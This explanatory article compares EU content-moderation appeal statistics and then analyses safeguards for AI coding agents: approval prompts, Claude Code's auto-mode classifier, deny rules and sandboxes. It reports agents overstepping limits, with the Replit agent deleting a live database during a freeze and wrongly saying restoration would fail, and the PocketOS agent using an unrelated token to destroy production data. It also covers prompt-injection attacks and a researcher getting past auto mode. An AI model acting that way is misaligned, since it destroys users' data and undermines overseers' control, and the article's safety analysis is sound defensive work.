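The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appeals to platforms since the Act took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses the largest platforms' own filings for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the independent dispute bodies.

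| Appeals | Number decided or submitted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, all platforms, first two years (European Commission) | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal, largest platforms, July–December 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Instagram account bans, January–June 2025 (Meta) | 11.9 million | 39% |
| Independent, where the body saw the content (Appeals Centre Europe) | 2,907 | 59% |
| Independent, account bans where the body saw the content (Appeals Centre Europe) | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

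These percentages are not error rates, because users choose which decisions to contest. Instagram banned 43.7 million EU accounts in those six months, 92% of them automatically, and restored 4.6 million after appeals. That is about 11% of the bans, although some of the appeals concerned earlier bans. Many of the other accounts were probably fakes whose owners didn't appeal, but some belonged to real people who gave up. Meta cautions that it restores some accounts for reasons other than error and doesn't restore every account banned by mistake.

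The share of contested items that are restored also varies with the alleged violation. Instagram restored 59% of contested items removed for adult nudity, 16% of those removed for hateful conduct, and 46% of those removed for child sexual exploitation. That last share is high for such a serious accusation, and each of those 13,940 restored items could have counted against a user's account.

Restoration rates also varied by language, with Instagram later restoring 6% of the Spanish-language content that its software had acted on automatically and 22% of the Danish. Meta had 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 23 for Danish across its two main services. The classifiers may have learned from fewer Danish examples, though Danish users may also appeal more often.

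People who appeal to have a harmful post taken down succeed less often. Users contested 514,515 of Instagram's decisions to leave a reported post up, and Instagram then removed only 8% of the posts. Independent reviewers are far more likely to side with these users. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 63% of the cases it reviewed about posts left up and 52% of those about removals.

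Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that independent bodies decided. Many of those losses probably reflect missing evidence. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of all decisions went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. The centre had more than 5,000 eligible disputes over account bans but could examine fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post, and others sent only the text of the user's profile.

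A default win does little for the user, since the platform can ignore it. If a default win automatically restored the account, platforms would have a strong reason to send the evidence, but they would also have to readmit some dangerous people when they missed the deadline. The Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so somebody in the EU whom Meta wrongly accuses of posting child sexual abuse material has to find another dispute body or go to court.

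## Approval prompts and automatic blocking for coding agents

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, needed a person's approval by default before it ran a risky command. Anthropic then made an automatic check the default, after a test in which people stopped 14% of dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. Social media companies mostly bring in human reviewers after the software has acted and a user has appealed. Approval prompts put the human decision before the action, which ought to be safer, so why people stopped so few dangerous commands is worth explaining.

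### From a request to a command

A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing login test". A language model writes an action in response, such as a command that runs the test. A surrounding program runs the command on the developer's computer and sends the result back to the model, which writes the next action. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. The commands are the ones a programmer would type, so they can edit a file, install software or delete a company's customer records, depending on what the computer has access to.

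A coding agent's proposed command can be wrong, and so can the verdict of any safety check on that command. The settings determine how much authority each output has.

| Setting | The agent's command | The check's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Advisory, because it waits for the user | No check |
| Prompts switched off | Takes effect at once | No check |
| Auto mode (Claude Code's automatic check) | Takes effect at once unless the check blocks it | Usually overridable, because the user can approve a blocked command |
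| Deny rule (a fixed ban on a command) | Does not run if it matches the rule | Mandatory until somebody changes the settings |

With prompts off, the user can still interrupt the agent, but hardly anyone can stop a command that finishes in a second.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He warned it eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr.

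Nothing in the software enforced the freeze, so the agent could still change the database. Lemkin's warnings were just part of the conversation text the model processed. They could make a deletion less likely but could not prevent it, so they were only advisory.

Lemkin got the data back, although the agent's messages had said that restoring the earlier version would not work. Other messages, widely quoted in news reports, described the agent as having panicked and ignored orders. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model generates them afterwards in response to questions. The app's set-up is more informative, because SaaStr says that the development and live versions used the same database, which Lemkin had not realised, so any mistake during development could destroy real data.

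Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one that customers depend on, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now gives a published app its own production (live) database. After eleven warnings, another would probably have achieved little, but an agent that works only on a development copy can make the same mistake without touching customers' data.

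### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted his company's data on April 24, 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. The agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it hit a problem with login credentials. It found a token, which works as a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

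PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to its own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

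Crane says both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but a human colleague would have understood that the rule covered it in spirit. A rule that depends on that understanding does not protect against an agent that lacks it. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, "are advisory, not enforcing".

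Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane, who created it to manage web addresses, says Railway offered no way to do so. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Both sides agree on what the token allowed, which was far more than the job needed.

Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately, so the agent had less protection from its own mistakes than a person using the website. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions. This doesn't make an agent less likely to delete the wrong database, but it makes the mistake much easier to reverse.

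### Instructing an agent and restricting it

One remedy for instructions that are only advice is to turn them into fixed limits. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, checked how often this is possible, using 481 public files of developers' standing instructions for Claude Code. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking every use of that command, which releases software to the public. But no built-in control can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because that depends on what counts as a secret.

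Yan found that only about 4 to 16% of 870 security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. Yan used a language model to classify the rules, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample. A team can enforce some of the other rules by writing extra code, such as a scanner that looks for passwords. But enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the file, and a developer who writes one gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

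The written rules do have some effect. Yan cites earlier work in which deleting one sentence about the permitted scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%. Agents follow instructions most of the time, which may be why developers rely on instructions as if they were enforced limits.

Sandeep Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a one-page rules file with a gate, a simple filter that refuses forbidden requests and contains no AI. With the gate in place, agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked all five attempts. In 45 runs with no gate and a file of neutral text, forbidden requests reached the test service in seven, although the service refused three of them. These numbers are far too small to show whether the rules file reduced the attempts, but they do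 show the gate working whether or not the agent followed the rules.

An agent can go wrong by ignoring good advice, but also by following poor advice, as the doctors did when they accepted a wrong diagnosis. Two of the rules in Dhuri's file conflicted on these tasks: one was to add a certain protection against duplicate requests, and the other was to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents stuck to the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added the protection, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

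### What people do with approval prompts

An approval prompt blocks a command until the user agrees to it, so it relies on the user rather than on the agent's obedience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts they see.

That figure is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of those plans, so they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when they see a reason to. Some of the difference in rejection rates must come from what users are judging, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way.

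The information shown in the approval prompt probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, while the usual prompt, a single-line raw command, is the least. If the command runs a script, the prompt shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

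*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems. The researchers could not count how often prompts prevented damage, because users don't report those cases.

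Developers tired of approval prompts click "allow", much as hospital doctors with alert fatigue dismiss drug warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from those approvals would learn to approve the kinds of requests its user had stopped reading.

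Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, according to the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Actions need closer review than code, because a command takes effect as soon as developers approve it, while they can correct bad code before releasing it. For six of seven types of action, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than others did. These figures are self-reported, and developers may misremember their habits, but few would exaggerate how often they skip close review.

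### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system applies the user's own fixed rules first. Most edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files then go ahead without a check, because developers can review and reverse the edits. The classifier checks nearly every other action before it runs.

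The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The designers removed those so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and can allow it.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changes to production systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Its decision can also depend on what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the command because it did not match the request, even though it was a normal command for an administrator.

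When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. The user can also look through recent blocks and approve one, so most blocks can be overridden. The exceptions are a few categories that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

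Auto mode also partly enforces users' instructions. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload changes, the classifier blocks uploads that it would normally allow. But Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises, "For a hard guarantee, add a deny rule instead." Lemkin's freeze would have had a better chance of holding under auto mode, but only a deny rule or a separate database would have guaranteed it.

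### The same commands, judged by people and by the classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had been changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

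People blocked 143 of them (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that people approved and allowed six that people blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. But it would also have required a prompt for every action.

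This is partly because the testers caught few dangerous commands overall. If their chance of catching one were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 it missed, but they caught six. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder than average for people to catch too. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could produce this pattern.

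A second check helps only by catching what the first one missed. An independent reviewer who caught 60% of dangerous commands would have stopped about 70 of the 116 and let 46 through, whereas the testers let 110 through. A second approval adds very little if the person giving it is hardly looking or tends to miss the same things as the first check.

The testers also got worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue therefore contributes, but it can't be the main explanation, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. Fewer prompts would help somewhat but would not make these testers good reviewers.

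### How far the result carries

Anthropic ran the test and sells the product that performed best in it. It also chose the commands, the testers' task and the measure. It published the unflattering numbers too, including the 116 misses, but another organisation would have to repeat the test before anyone relied on the exact figures.

The testers also had little reason to care. They were working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and some may have assumed that a paid study would not let them do any damage. A developer with two years of work on the machine would probably look more carefully, but we don't know how much more, and the survey finding about people who work on safety-critical systems is a reason not to assume a large difference.

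Another gap in the test is that it didn't measure how many harmless commands people reject. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, so they can't be wrongly rejecting much more than 3% of harmless commands. People in the test rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that people reject dangerous commands more often than harmless ones, although the two figures come from different groups. The problem with approval prompts is that people very rarely reject anything, rather than that they reject at random.

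Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

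This evidence is closer to real work, but nobody assigned developers to one mode or the other. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more high-risk work and would look worse even if the checking were excellent. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer without a pause, which gives them more chances to go wrong and biases the comparison the other way. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so serious harm must be much rarer across all sessions.

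### What the classifier gets wrong

In an earlier internal test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, such as by deleting something the user had not asked it to delete. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model.

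In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for example, is asking for a tidier set of proposed changes, not authorising the agent to overwrite a shared history that colleagues depend on. People also disagree about such requests, and only the user knows what they meant.

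Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so people may well have caught some that the classifier missed. This is more encouraging about human review than the August test, probably because these employees were working on their own projects. But the 52 actions can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

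The classifier's two stages show that stricter screening blocks more harmless actions. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss only 6.6% of overreaching ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 850 | 0.7 |
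| Both stages | About 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage thus avoids about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. This is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action does more than 780 times as much harm as a false block. Losing a scratch file plainly isn't that harmful, but losing a production database could be, so a company might sensibly want the strict version on the few machines that can reach its live data. It couldn't use the strict version everywhere, because so many blocks would bring back the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace.

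Even with both stages, about five of every six blocks in this example would be false, for the same reason that most activations of a rarely needed aircraft system can be false. False blocks matter much less than false activations in an aircraft, because the agent normally has to retry only once, using a different method, and the user may never notice.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of safety. Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and Anthropic offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

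Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers write that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. This advice can be reconciled with the 13.6% catch rate the company has just reported if the emphasis is on "careful". Somebody who checks ten commands on a system they know, because a mistake would be catastrophic, is doing a different job from somebody clicking through the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. A company that requires human review of all production changes may get the second kind of review.

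### Willison's objections

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read commentary on AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve commands all day, but argues that it is still not good enough. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that a classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands lets 11% through. At that rate, if an agent produced ten dangerous commands over a year, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would run.

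Willison (2026) also distrusts the method. When auto mode first appeared in March, he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are non-deterministic, so the same input may not always produce the same verdict. Developers can work out what a fixed rule will block by reading it, but they can only test a classifier and hope that the next case resembles the ones they tested.

Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. An accident is unlikely to find the classifier's weakest point, but an attacker can search for it, so an error rate measured on accidents may be far too low for attacks. Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The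 test is also weak evidence about the classifier itself, because the models hardly ever followed the hidden instructions even without it. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off.

Another outside test is more informative about the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic points out that these attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

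Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past auto mode in most of his runs, and in a few of them the classifier blocked the agent's own attempt to clean up (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). A false block is usually harmless in coding because the work can wait, but in these runs blocking the cleanup was more dangerous than allowing it.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

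Willison prefers to protect users with a sandbox, a closed-off environment that fixes in advance which files a command can open and which internet addresses it can contact. The agent can run any command inside it. Because commands can't delete files outside the sandbox's limits, this protection doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command or working out what the user meant. It also doesn't weaken as the agent runs more commands.

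Unlike the human testers in Anthropic's study, a sandbox also fails in different circumstances from a classifier. It fails when somebody sets it up badly, for instance by leaving a powerful token inside, but a misunderstood request doesn't affect it. Auto mode and a sandbox can run together, so the sandbox still limits any command that the classifier wrongly allows. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, similarly keeps fixed bans on the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and lets the classifier judge the rest.

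Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and until they do, tasks that need the internet or the rest of the computer don't work. A developer who meets enough of these false blocks may loosen the sandbox more than necessary or stop using it, just as drivers switch off a speed warning that beeps at the wrong time.

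A sandbox also helps much less when an agent needs access to something it might destroy, such as a production database that a developer has asked it to repair. A sandbox would probably have prevented the damage at PocketOS, where the agent was working on a test system and didn't need a token that could delete the live one. In the database case, the classifier can still check whether a command fits the request, and a person can still check the plan, but the developer needs a backup that the agent can't delete in case both get it wrong.
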